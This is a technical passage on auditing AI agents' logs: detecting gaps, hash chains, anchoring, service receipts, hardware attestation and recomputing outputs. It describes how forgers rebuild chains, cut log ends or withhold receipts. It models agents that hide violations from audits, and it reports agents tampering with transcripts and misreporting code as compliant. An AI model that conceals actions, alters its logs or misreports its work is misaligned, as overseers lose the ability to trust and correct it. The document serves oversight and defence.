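| Subagent session stored elsewhere | A delegation and a reply with no calls between them | The subagent's own log |
| Restart | A call with no result, a new session ID, or no closing entry | The machine's system log |
| Missing timestamps | Entries without times, or long runs of entries with the same time | Outside logs of the same calls |
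| Expired retention | Nothing before a certain date, in any session | Backups and outside services |
| Reasoning replaced by a summary | A few lines of text beside a large count of reasoning tokens | The model provider, if it kept the original |
| Sampling or a size limit | Whole runs missing, or a trace that stops at a round number | The logging configuration |

Token counts are useful here because software often records them even when it leaves out the text. A token is the unit in which models process text, usually a word or part of one. The input count normally rises with each step of a run, as the harness adds results to the prompt. A sharp fall partway through suggests compaction, and the auditor should then check whether the harness condensed only the prompt or also discarded the original entries.

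Truncation raises a similar problem. A harness may shorten a long file before passing it to the model, in which case the shortened log entry accurately records what the model saw. But logging software may also shorten its own copy afterwards, leaving the log with less than the model saw. Smyth and colleagues' test looks for a distinctive line from each file, so if the logging software cut that line, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the agent never opened the file. The cut may not be obvious, because OpenTelemetry allows software to shorten a message while keeping the surrounding structure valid.

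Sharif's format requires an agent that resumes after a crash to add an error entry documenting the gap. If the agent never resumes, a monitoring system should write the closing entry instead. The log then has a proper ending, but the monitoring system may have no information about when or why the agent stopped. Most logs follow no such rule, so a restart may appear only as two sessions with an unexplained gap between them.

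Claude Code's default retention period is 30 days, while Sharif recommends at least 12 months for systems that EU law classes as high-risk and six months for others. Expiry should remove every session of the same age, so it is a poor explanation for one missing session when others from the same time remain. Sharif's format makes lawful deletions of single entries visible, because a replacement entry keeps the original's ID and time and gives the reason.

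A transcript cut off by a size limit can be just as easy to recognise. LangSmith, a commercial tracing service, allows at most 25,000 recorded operations per trace, according to Solozobov. A trace with exactly 25,000 has probably lost its end, where the final report would be.

An innocent explanation for missing entries needs its own evidence. A restart should appear in the machine's system log, and sampling should appear in the logging configuration that was in force at the time. Without such records, the explanation rests only on the operator's word.

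### Estimating the missing share

An auditor inspecting a transcript can find only the gaps that leave visible signs. To estimate how much else is missing, the auditor needs a list of events from a source that the log's writer did not control, such as the hosting service's record of requests. The auditor draws a random sample of events from that list and checks whether each one appears in the agent's log.

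Suppose the auditor draws 100 events at random and finds all 100 in the log. The log may still be incomplete, since the sample could have missed the gaps. If a share p of all events is missing from the log, the chance of finding all 100 is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of the events are missing. By a shortcut called the rule of three, if a random sample of n events turns up no gaps, the 95% upper bound on the missing share is about 3/n. A bound of 1% requires roughly 300 events, and a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000.

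Now suppose that a company's agents made 12,000 requests to the hosting service in a month, and that the auditor finds only 96 of the 100 sampled requests in the company's log. The best estimate of the missing share is 4%, or 480 requests. The rule of three no longer applies, but the exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 8.9%, or about 1,070 requests. If the missing share were that high, a sample of 100 would contain four or fewer gaps only 5% of the time.

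The auditor should then look at the four gaps. If they all fall within the same ten minutes, a restart probably caused them. If they all came from one subagent, its session is probably stored somewhere else. If the four missing requests deleted files, in a month when most requests only read them, the gaps would be much more worrying than the auditor would expect from the 4% alone.

A sample drawn from the log itself cannot reveal omissions, because a missing entry has no chance of being selected. Suppose that, in the file review, the hosting service recorded 40 fetches and the company's log only 31. An auditor who checked all 31 entries against the service's record could find a match for every one, even though 22.5% of the fetches were missing from the log. Ten events drawn at random from the service's record would include at least one of the nine missing fetches about 95% of the time, though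 with only 40 events the auditor should check them all. Sampling from the log can detect invented entries, which would have no counterpart in the service's record, so a thorough audit compares the two records in both directions.

The result depends on how the auditor matches events, because a loose rule will hide real gaps and a strict one will report false ones. One tool call can cause several requests if the software retries after an error, and two clocks may disagree by a few seconds. The auditor should decide beforehand how far apart the times may be, and should not let one log entry account for two separate events.

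Random sampling is also a poor way to catch a single deliberate deletion. If someone removed one entry out of 12,000, a sample of 100 would include it less than 1% of the time. Even if someone removed 120 entries, the sample would miss all of them about 37% of the time. The auditor should compare every event that matters individually, such as payments, deletions and permission changes.

The bound applies only to the kind of event the outside source records. A hosting service's records can show which files an agent fetched, but not which commands it ran on the company's own machine.

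## Establishing custody with tamper-evident logs

An altered log can still have every required field and match an outside service's count of requests. For details that no outside service records, such as the wording of an approval, the auditor depends on the chain of custody, which is the documented record of who held the log, in what order, and who could have changed it.

### Drawing up a custody table

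The auditor traces the record from the event to their own copy. At each stage, they ask who could write or delete entries and what would reveal the tampering. This table does this for the review of the 40 files, assuming the agent ran on an engineer's laptop and the company copies its logs to a server every night.

| Stage | Who could write or delete | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness captures the call | The operator, through the harness's code and settings; the agent, if it can reach a tool by another route | The hosting service's log |
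| The entry sits in a file on the laptop | The agent, with the engineer's permissions; the engineer; an intruder | Nothing, until the nightly copy |
| The log travels to the server | Whoever maintains the copying script | A comparison with the laptop's file, if it still exists |
| The server stores the log | The company's administrators; an automatic deletion rule | Backups; the server's record of who logged in |
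| An employee exports the log for the audit | That employee | A second export by someone else |
| The auditor keeps a copy | The auditor's staff | A fingerprint of the file, taken on receipt |

The middle column lists everyone able to change the log, including honest engineers. The auditor should fill it in from the permissions in force during the run, which may differ from today's, and can check it by trying to write to the log from the agent's account. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites investigators' figures that at least 20% of the agents in the OpenAI incident showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, so listing the agent is more than a theoretical precaution.

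An item in the last column is useful only if the people in the middle column can't alter it. For example, the server's login record would expose an administrator who deleted entries, unless that administrator can edit the login record too.

Some operators would have little to put in the last column. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) analyses a hypothetical agent that checks invoices and writes a monthly statement of the exceptions it found. If an employee later altered the exception log, nobody could detect the change from the statement, because nothing ties the statement to what happened.

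Cryptography can fill some of these gaps by making a log tamper-evident, meaning later changes can be detected, though not necessarily prevented.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns any data, from one word to a whole disk, into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, which most of the systems below use, produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same hash or to recover an unknown text from its hash.

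A hash depends on the exact bytes of its input, so two programs that write the same log entry with its fields in a different order will get different hashes. Log formats therefore need one fixed way to write an entry. The documentation for *halo-record*, an open-source logging package for AI agents, specifies a published standard for this, so any program can recompute the hash.

A signer computes a digital signature from the data and a private key, which stays secret. Anyone may have the matching public key and use it to check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly those bytes, but not who that was. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an Internet-Draft for packaging an agent's session as a single checkable file, places the public key in the same package and acknowledges that nobody else vouches for it. An auditor should therefore get the key by another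 route, since a forger could sign a fake session with a new key pair and include the matching public key.

### A four-entry hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both its content and that earlier hash. Here is a short chain, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Recorded action | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
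| 1 | List the folder | 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | Open customer_keys.txt | 3f9a | b27c |
| 3 | Open refunds.py | b27c | 81d0 |
| 4 | Write findings.md | 81d0 | e645 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Open readme.txt". An auditor who recomputes its hash gets 5c13, which doesn't match the stored b27c. If the forger also replaces b27c with 5c13, entry 2 passes that check, but entry 3 still contains b27c as the previous hash, so the link between them is broken.

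A more careful forger corrects entry 3 as well. This changes entry 3's hash to 0ae8, so the forger must also correct entry 4, whose hash becomes 97f2. The chain now passes every internal check, because computing a hash requires no secret. The only remaining sign of tampering is that the chain ends in 97f2 instead of e645, and only someone who kept a copy of e645 would notice. If the operator had signed e645, the forger would also need the operator's private key to sign 97f2.

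Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the forger deletes entry 4 and changes nothing else, the other three entries still form a valid chain.

The auditor also has to check what each hash covers. In Stone's draft, it covers seven fields, including the tool's name and the time, but not the call's inputs, its outputs or any error message. Someone could change the logged names of all 31 files the agent fetched, or make a failed call look successful, and the log would still pass the draft's verification procedure. The draft states that a change to any field is detectable, which is wrong for these three.

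A failed check can also have an innocent cause. The developer of *waxseal*, another logging package, describes a company that added fields to the hash calculation without marking which version each entry used. Every old entry then failed verification, although nobody had touched the log. Before treating failures as tampering, the auditor should check whether they begin or end at a software update.

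### Forward integrity

A logging machine can make a chain harder to rebuild by adding a message authentication code (MAC) to each entry. A MAC is a fingerprint computed from the data and a secret key, so nobody can produce it without the key. However, the machine has to hold that key to write the log, so an intruder who takes over the machine can use the key to rewrite earlier entries.

Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining the property that prevents this, which is known as forward integrity. An intruder who obtains today's key still cannot alter yesterday's entries undetected. Bellare and Yee worked on it in the late 1990s, and Bellare and Yee (2001) applied the idea to access logs on machines that someone might break into. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, proposed a similar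 method, which Ma and Tsudik describe in roughly these steps:

1. The logging machine and a trusted server agree on a secret starting key.
2. The machine writes an entry, links it to the hash chain and computes a MAC with the current key.
3. It puts the key through a one-way function to produce the next key, and erases the old one.
4. The server, which still has the starting key, can recompute all the later keys and check any MAC.

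An intruder who gains access after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501. They can use it to forge that entry and all later ones, but not to compute the key for entry 499.

Ma and Tsudik identify two weaknesses. An intruder can delete the latest entries, which are the ones most likely to record the break-in, and the server can't detect the deletion unless it has a record of how many entries there should be. An intruder can also alter entries that the server hasn't yet received and recompute the hash chain to match. The MACs on those entries are then wrong, but the last MAC in the log, made with the stolen key, is valid. An auditor who has the server check only the last MAC will be falsely assured, so the server should check all of them.

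Ma and Tsudik's own scheme merges the signatures or MACs into one running value and changes the key each time. An intruder who removes entries can't compute the value for the shorter log. In the basic version, the machine also doesn't keep the separate signatures, so the intruder can't find that earlier value in the file.

All of these schemes assume that the logging machine was uncompromised for a while before the intruder came. An AI agent that runs with its user's permissions may be able to read the key from the first entry onwards, in which case forward integrity protects none of the log. The logger needs to run under an account the agent cannot use, or preferably on a separate machine.

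### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Proving that an entry belongs to a long hash chain is cumbersome because the auditor has to follow the chain from that entry to its end. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, remains.

With four entries, the software hashes entries 1 and 2 together, hashes entries 3 and 4 together, and combines the two results into the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the tree, the operator supplies the entry, the hash of entry 1, and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The auditor hashes entry 2, combines that hash with the hash of entry 1, combines the result with the hash of entries 3 and 4, and checks that the final result matches the root.

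Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A million entries need 20 levels (2^20 is 1,048,576), so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The operator does not have to disclose any other entries, which matters if they contain customers' data.

The auditor still needs a copy of the root that the operator could not have replaced. The operator can provide one through anchoring, which means sending each root to a witness outside its control soon after computing it. The witness learns nothing useful about the entries from the root, but the operator can no longer change them without producing a different root. Anchoring also exposes an operator that keeps two internally valid versions of a log and gives a different one to each side in a dispute.

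Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare five arrangements:

| Where the root goes | What the auditor has to trust | Who can check the log |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The operator | The operator |
| Into a signed file | The holder of the signing key | Anyone with the public key |
| To a transparency log, a public list that its operator may only add to | The operator of that list | Anyone with the proof |
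| To a timestamping authority, a service that signs the time at which it received a hash | That authority | Anyone with its certificate |
| To a public blockchain | The blockchain's continued operation | Anyone with the entry and its proof |

For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. If two companies have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper than a blockchain. They recommend a blockchain for disputes where the parties never agreed on whom to trust. They tested only their own system, so the comparison is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

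### What an intact log does not establish

A log can pass all of these checks and still mislead an auditor in four ways, each of which needs its own remedy.

**An entry may have been false when it was written.** Stone's draft concedes that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain, and that the log's timestamps are the agent's own claims. The software that sends calls to tools should therefore write the entries itself, from what it sent and received, under an account the agent cannot use. This guards against invented calls, but not against a real command that prints a false statement. Records signed by outside services can provide further support.

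**The log may omit an event.** An omission breaks no link in the chain, so checking the chain won't reveal it. To prevent omissions, the software should log each proposed tool call, wait for confirmation that the entry is saved, and only then run the call. If the machine crashes partway through, the log will contain a call without a result, which an auditor can investigate. This works only if the agent can't reach its tools any other way, so the operator also has to block its direct access to the network and to passwords.

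**The end of a log may be missing.** Anchoring the latest hash outside the log, preferably with the number of entries, makes this detectable. For example, a witness that holds "4 entries, ending in e645" will expose a log that stops at entry 3. Records of anything the agent did after the latest anchor could still be deleted without detection.

**Someone with the keys may have rebuilt the whole chain.** The remedy is to have different people administer the log and sign it, with neither group able to do the other's job. Splitting these jobs between two departments of one company may be enough to stop a dishonest administrator. This is less convincing if the company itself has a reason to rewrite the log, in which case a customer should insist that someone outside the company hold either the signing key or the anchors.

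For the laptop in the custody table, the easiest improvement would be to send each log entry to a separate machine as the harness writes it. Otherwise, the agent could rewrite the file at any time before the nightly copy.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, published in September 2026, combines most of these methods in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. Its recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with eight parts:

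- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks on it
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and earlier outputs behind it
- the versions of the code
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

An auditor can compare the proposed action with the executed command to see whether something changed the call on its way to the tool. The recorder leaves out the chain of thought, partly because model providers may forbid logging it.

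The recorder links the entries in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100, combines each tree's root with the previous one, and posts the result to a public blockchain. If an operator deletes a whole batch, the next batch refers to a missing root. The full content of each entry is encrypted with its own key and stored elsewhere, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. However, someone who obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

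The overhead is low. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Closing a batch and signing its root took around 30 milliseconds, which a working system could do in the background. Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which is built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a test network to measure the computation each anchor needs, but they assumed the prices.

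Anchoring the log more often costs more but shortens the time in which changes could go undetected. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of activity unanchored. Batches of 10 would cut this to 10 seconds but raise the layer-2 cost to $22.95. Batches of 1,000 would lower the cost to 23 cents but leave about 17 minutes unanchored.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested detection by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the last entry because no entry follows it. Adding the Merkle tree caught them all, but only anchoring exposed a second version of the log. These results mostly confirm that the software works as the mathematics implies. The chain test also left the later hashes unchanged, and a forger who recalculated them would have defeated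 a hash chain used alone.

The design is not meant to guarantee a complete log. If an action bypasses the recorder, or somebody suppresses an event before its batch closes, the log will not reveal the omission. The operator could also delay an anchor, so someone outside has to check that anchors arrive on time. If the operator loses the encrypted content, the blockchain will prove only that a log once existed.

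### Halo-record

Brian Kuan's Halo-record is a simpler system that companies can already install. It adds an entry to a hash chain for each tool call, model call, data access and approval. It stores hashes and edited summaries of the arguments to keep passwords and personal data out of the log. A vendor can give the log to a customer, who can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission.

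According to the documentation, the operator can still delete a bad day's entries and recalculate the chain, or never log an event at all. Halo-record therefore lets an outside witness periodically store the number of entries and the latest hash. This exposes later deletions, but not events that never reached the log. Zorz (2026) points out in *Halo-record* that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the customer.

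Kuan told Zorz in August 2026 that vendors adopt the package because it helps them close deals, but that most users were still engineers and security researchers trying it out. An auditor examining a Halo-record log should ask who ran the witness and when it last received a hash. Without an outside witness, the log is little better evidence against its operator than an ordinary file.

### How auditing affects concealment

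An agent that expects its log to be audited may act differently. Gans and Holden model this in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (working paper, October 2026). In their economic model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding the evidence. The agent's provider audits at random and sets the penalty for a detected violation. The model assumes that the agent knows the audit rate and picks whatever scores best under the objective the provider wrote.

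A small invented example shows the main result. Obeying the rules scores zero. An audit detects an open violation 80% of the time and a hidden one 20% of the time, hiding costs 4 points, and the penalty is 50 points. One agent would gain 5 points from breaking the rules, and another would gain 10. Their expected scores are:

| Choice | 10% of runs audited | 20% of runs audited |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 5, violates openly | 1 | −3 |
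| Gain of 5, hides it | 0 | −1 |
| Gain of 10, violates openly | 6 | 2 |
| Gain of 10, hides it | 5 | 4 |

At the lower audit rate, both agents do best by violating openly. Doubling the rate deters the agent with less to gain, but the other now does better by hiding its violations. The chance of catching that agent falls from 8% (10% times 80%) to 4% (20% times 20%). A provider that looked only at how often it caught violators might overestimate the improvement.

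In this example, deterring both agents requires auditing more than 60% of runs or setting a much larger penalty. With a penalty of 3,000 points, auditing slightly more than 1% of runs would be enough. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent in the model under three conditions: the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. Rare audits with severe penalties also give an agent the most reason to find out which runs the provider will check.

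The result changes if the agent can erase the evidence. Suppose the second agent could remove every trace with 4 points of effort. It would then score 6 by violating, whatever the audit rate or penalty, so an operator has a reason to protect its logs before it pays for more audits. The provider would have to make erasure harder or reduce the advantage of cheating, for example by giving credit for stopping. If an honest report that the task could not be done earned 7 points, the agent would do better to stop.

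The model is theoretical, and Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, stresses that its result is a prediction, not a measured failure rate. The most doubtful assumption is that an agent responds to penalties as the model requires. A trained agent may not weigh a penalty as its developer intended, and Gans and Holden note that a nominal penalty need not change which action an agent prefers. They add that an agent may spend nothing of its own to hide evidence if it uses the provider's computers, which would make concealment more attractive than in the example.

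*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a separate model of the OpenAI incident. A more credible check on how an agent got its answer creates a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence, and an agent that can access the record may defeat a stricter check. The paper does not present this as an argument against auditing.

Protecting the log may also shift concealment to the agent's reports and code. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* presents an experiment in which agents worked on small coding tasks and could not tamper with their logs. Even so, 22% of their reports described rule-breaking code as compliant, and 33% of their solutions disguised a special case as a general rule.

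## Obtaining records that neither the agent nor its operator writes

To check whether a tamper-evident log was true when it was written, an auditor needs a record that neither the agent nor its operator wrote. In the review of the 40 files, the hosting service already kept one for its own purposes. Researchers have proposed producing such records deliberately, using the services an agent calls, secure hardware, or reruns of the model.

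### What a second source adds

Suppose the agent also found a leaked password during its review and told the user it had disabled the password at the hosting service. The auditor starts with no view either way, so she puts the odds that the agent disabled it at 1 to 1.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence determines how far it should move those odds. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the action happened than if it didn't. If agents report such an action 95% of the time when they have carried it out and 50% of the time when they haven't, the ratio is 95/50, or 1.9. The auditor multiplies the even odds by 1.9 and gets 1.9 to 1, a probability of 1.9/2.9, or 66%.

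Suppose the hosting service issues a signed receipt for 95% of the passwords it disables and, by mistake, for 1% of those it doesn't. A receipt then has a likelihood ratio of 95, which raises the odds to 180.5 to 1 and the probability to 99.4%. The table applies these invented figures to several cases.

| Evidence | Ratio of the second item | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report alone | – | 1.9 | 66% |
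| Report, and a log copied from it | 1 | 1.9 | 66% |
| Report, and an independent receipt | 95 | 180.5 | 99.4% |
| Report, and a receipt that can share its faults | 4.75 | 9.0 | 90% |
| Report, but no receipt from a service that issues them | 0.05 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Report, but no receipt from a service that never issues them | 1 | 1.9 | 66% |

A log that the operator's software copies from the report contains the same claim whether or not it is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the auditor learns nothing from it. An auditor who treated ten copies of the report as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.9 ten times and conclude that the claim was 99.8% likely to be true.

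Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two sources fail independently, meaning that a false receipt is no more likely than usual when the agent's report is false. A shared fault would break this assumption. The harness might, for example, connect the agent by mistake to the hosting service's test system, which signs with the same key as the live one. The agent would report success in good faith and the receipt would match, but the leaked password would still work. If faults like this produced a receipt alongside 20% of false reports, the receipt's ratio would fall to 95/20, or 4.75, and the probability to 90%.

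The auditor should therefore ask what could make both sources wrong together. The operator may own the service or hold its signing key. The service may also copy part of its record, such as the purpose of a request, from whatever the agent sent. To avoid this, the May 2026 version of Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft has services record each request as they observed it, rather than as the agent described it. If the operator chooses which receipts to hand over, it is also unlikely to include those that contradict the report.

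### Receipts from the service that received the call

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that services issue signed receipts for all the calls they receive from agents. The model is Apple's Find My network, in which strangers' iPhones report where they detected a lost tag, in encrypted messages that only the tag's owner can read. Figuera's protocol, Sello, distinguishes the operator from the agent's owner, the person or company it acts for, because many agents run on systems that their owners don't control. It works as follows:

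1. The owner gets an authorisation token for the agent, which the agent will use to identify itself to services. The token contains the owner's public encryption key, and its issuer signs it so that nobody can substitute another key.
2. The agent sends the token with its request. The service checks the issuer's signature and then carries out or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of what it received and returned.
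4. The service encrypts the receipt with the owner's key and signs the result with its own private key.
5. The service publishes the signed receipt to a transparency log, which returns a proof of inclusion.
6. The owner later searches the log for the hash of the token, checks each receipt's proof and signature, and decrypts it.

Figuera's security analysis assumes an attacker who controls the agent and all the operator's systems, but has neither the services' signing keys nor the owner's decryption key. Such an attacker cannot forge or alter a receipt. Readers of the public log cannot see a receipt's contents, and nobody can remove a published receipt without leaving evidence. The arguments are informal but rest on standard cryptography. Someone who steals a service's signing key could backdate the time written inside a receipt, so after a theft the owner judges each receipt by when the log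 received it.

The owner has to know about every token. If the operator obtained a second token for the agent, a search for the first would miss the receipts issued under the second. The owner also needs the original requests, because the receipts contain only their hashes.

One of Sello's rules could hide a real event. To catch services that issue the same receipt twice, the owner counts receipts as one event if they have the same service, token, action and hashes, and timestamps in the same second. If an agent made the same payment twice in the same second and got identical replies, the owner would count only one payment.

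Creating and checking receipts takes little computing time. On Figuera's laptop, a service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and an owner took 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt took up 467 bytes, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. These figures leave out the delay in sending receipts to a real public log, because Figuera tested with a mock one. A service could answer the agent first and send the receipt in the background, but a crash in between might then lose the receipt.

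### Gaps in the receipts

Figuera reports that no service had adopted Sello in 2026, and concedes that none had a reason to. Services would have a reason if regulators required receipts, payment systems paid only the services that issue them, or customers paid more for services that do. Owners would also need a trustworthy directory of the services' public keys. Sello so far uses a single signed file for this. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, found that formats for sharing audit logs between organisations were emerging but that none had been widely adopted.

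As the last two rows of the table show, a missing receipt is strong evidence only if the service normally issues receipts. The auditor needs a list of participating services and the dates they joined, preferably from the services themselves.

Some products offer "receipts" that the operator's side signs. Of those Figuera surveyed, Agent Receipts has the agent's own platform sign them, and Pipelock uses a program that the operator runs beside the agent. These receipts are closer to a tamper-evident operator's log, so an auditor should ask who holds the signing key before giving them extra weight. Published comparisons also need checking, since Figuera's table marks Signet as lacking signatures from the receiving service, but the accompanying text describes a version in which the receiving server signs with its own key.

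Local actions produce no receipts, because an agent that edits a file or runs tests on an engineer's laptop sends nothing to an outside service. An owner who finds an empty log of receipts therefore cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or worked only locally.

A service could also collude with the operator and sign a receipt for something that never happened. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services. A real purchase might produce receipts from a shop, a bank and a courier, so a receipt from the shop alone would be suspicious. If all three colluded, the owner could not detect it.

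The log's operator can mislead the owner by withholding receipts. If it returns only 10 of 20 matching receipts, those 10 will still pass every check. The owner could guard against this by downloading the whole log, or services could publish to several logs. Figuera also suggests that a log could sign a statement that its search results are complete, but Sello does not yet provide this.

### Remote attestation

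For actions on a machine that no service observes, an auditor may be able to get evidence from the hardware. In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software running on it, using a key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to extract. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF as RFC 9334, define the roles involved:

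- **Attester:** the machine that produces evidence about itself, such as a cloud server running an agent.
- **Verifier:** whoever checks that evidence against known-good values, which might come from the harness's developer. The verifier also relies on the chip's manufacturer to vouch for the hardware.
- **Relying party:** whoever acts on the verifier's result, in this case the auditor.

The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back, and shows that result to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to the verifier. An auditor who doubts the operator may prefer the background-check model, because the auditor can more easily choose the verifier.

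*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence is produced. The server loads a program into an enclave, a hardware-isolated area of the machine, and the hardware records a hash of the program, called a measurement. After the program produces its output, the hardware signs, at the program's request, a document containing the measurement and a hash of the input and output. The verifier computes the expected measurement from the program's published code, compares it with the one in the document, and checks the signature and the hash of the input and output. In the paper's tests, these checks caught all ten modified programs, all 100 altered documents and all 100 altered responses.

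The signature matters because the measurement comes from a machine the verifier doesn't control. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) omits signatures from a simulation in which a single process takes and checks the measurements, explaining that a signature would add nothing there. An operator that measures and checks its own agent this way gives an outside auditor no independent evidence.

### What a measurement proves

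A matching measurement shows which program the enclave loaded, and the signed hash ties a particular input and output to that program. If the measurement includes a model's parameters, it can also identify the model. Anything outside the enclave remains unproven. Jin and colleagues' agent, for instance, called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet, so their measurement covered the program that called the model but not the model itself.

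The measurement doesn't show whether the model's statements are true. Suppose an enclave had run both the harness and the model during the review of the 40 files. The attestation would show that the approved model wrote that it had reviewed all 40, but that statement would still be false. The attestation would also show that the approved harness logged 31 fetches, which would make the log much stronger evidence against the model's report.

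Jin and colleagues used attestation to prove that a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's responses, had run. They warn against advertising this as proof of safety. The guardrail they tested for unsafe content caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and a malicious developer could study its public code to find ways past it.

Attestation may be most useful to an auditor when it protects the logging software. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system built for this purpose. Omega runs agents at the lowest of three privilege levels. The software that intercepts and logs their actions runs at a higher level, where the agents cannot change it. This arrangement could cover many local actions because it does not need an outside service to take part. However, Omega assumes that approved software behaves as expected, so a faulty logging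 program would still have a valid attestation.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents a system for supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job someone authorised. An auditor using it would also have to judge whether the rules derived from that job were strict enough.

### Weaknesses and overheads of secure hardware

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) demonstrated on current server processors that someone with physical access to a server can forge its attestations using less than $1,000 of equipment. They also passed the checks for Nvidia's confidential computing, its secure mode for GPUs, while running work without any protection. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope for their products. The main defence is to confirm that the server is in a data centre whose owner the user trusts.

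Attestation is poor evidence against an operator that owns the server, because the operator has the access needed to forge the result. It is better evidence if the operator rents the server from a cloud company and has no physical access to it. The auditor then has to trust the cloud company, as Jin and colleagues trust Amazon.

An operator can still have some access to a rented machine. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, software that manages groups of servers, can enter an attested virtual machine and read sensitive data inside it. Their system therefore attests the application separately and gives the decryption keys only to the application. This added about 15 milliseconds to a hardware attestation that took 1.16 seconds.

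Estimates of the effect on a model's speed differ widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 GPU, while Schambach and colleagues measured 35–63% on the newer H200. Both used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so model size does not explain the gap. The slowdown comes largely from encrypting the data that passes between the main processor and the GPU, and both groups found that it shrinks as the GPU does more work per transfer. Schambach and colleagues used short inputs and compressed the model to 8 bits for speed, so encryption may have taken up a larger share of the total time in their tests.

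Neither figure can safely be applied to a large agent model. Chrapek and colleagues note that the links between H100s are unprotected, so a model spread over several must send data through the main processor, which is much slower. An operator would have to measure the overhead on its own workload.

### Recomputing the model's output

An outside party with a copy of the model can check an output without secure hardware by running the model again on the recorded prompt. The two outputs may differ slightly even if everyone is honest, because GPUs round numbers as they add them. The rounded sum can depend on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once.

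*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by fixing the other source of variation, chance. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the server typically adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier start from the same seed, a number that determines the noise, they should nearly always pick the same token. The verifier runs the recorded output through the model and measures how far each recorded token's total falls below that of the token it would have picked.

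More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the test detected a provider that had secretly compressed the model to 4 bits, and it added no overhead for the provider. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and for one model the basic version of the test missed the smallest changes if the two sides used different GPUs. Someone also has to fix the seed before the run, because otherwise the operator could try different seeds until the model wrote a report the operator liked.

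Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints of the model's internal state, which revealed the 4-bit compression after two tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that a text and an internal state match, so a dishonest provider could write a text by hand, run the model over it and obtain a perfect fingerprint. The test with a shared seed is therefore more useful to an auditor who suspects a forged final report.

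An exact match is also possible. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that two widely used programs for running models each gave identical results, down to the last bit, when the GPU type, software and settings, and number of simultaneous requests were the same. The exceptions came from code for some compressed models that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Most operators would only need to add the number of simultaneous requests at each step to their logs. Cankaya also built an emulator that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, so a verifier may not need the same hardware. Exact matching prevents an operator from hiding messages in the small differences that a statistical test has to tolerate.

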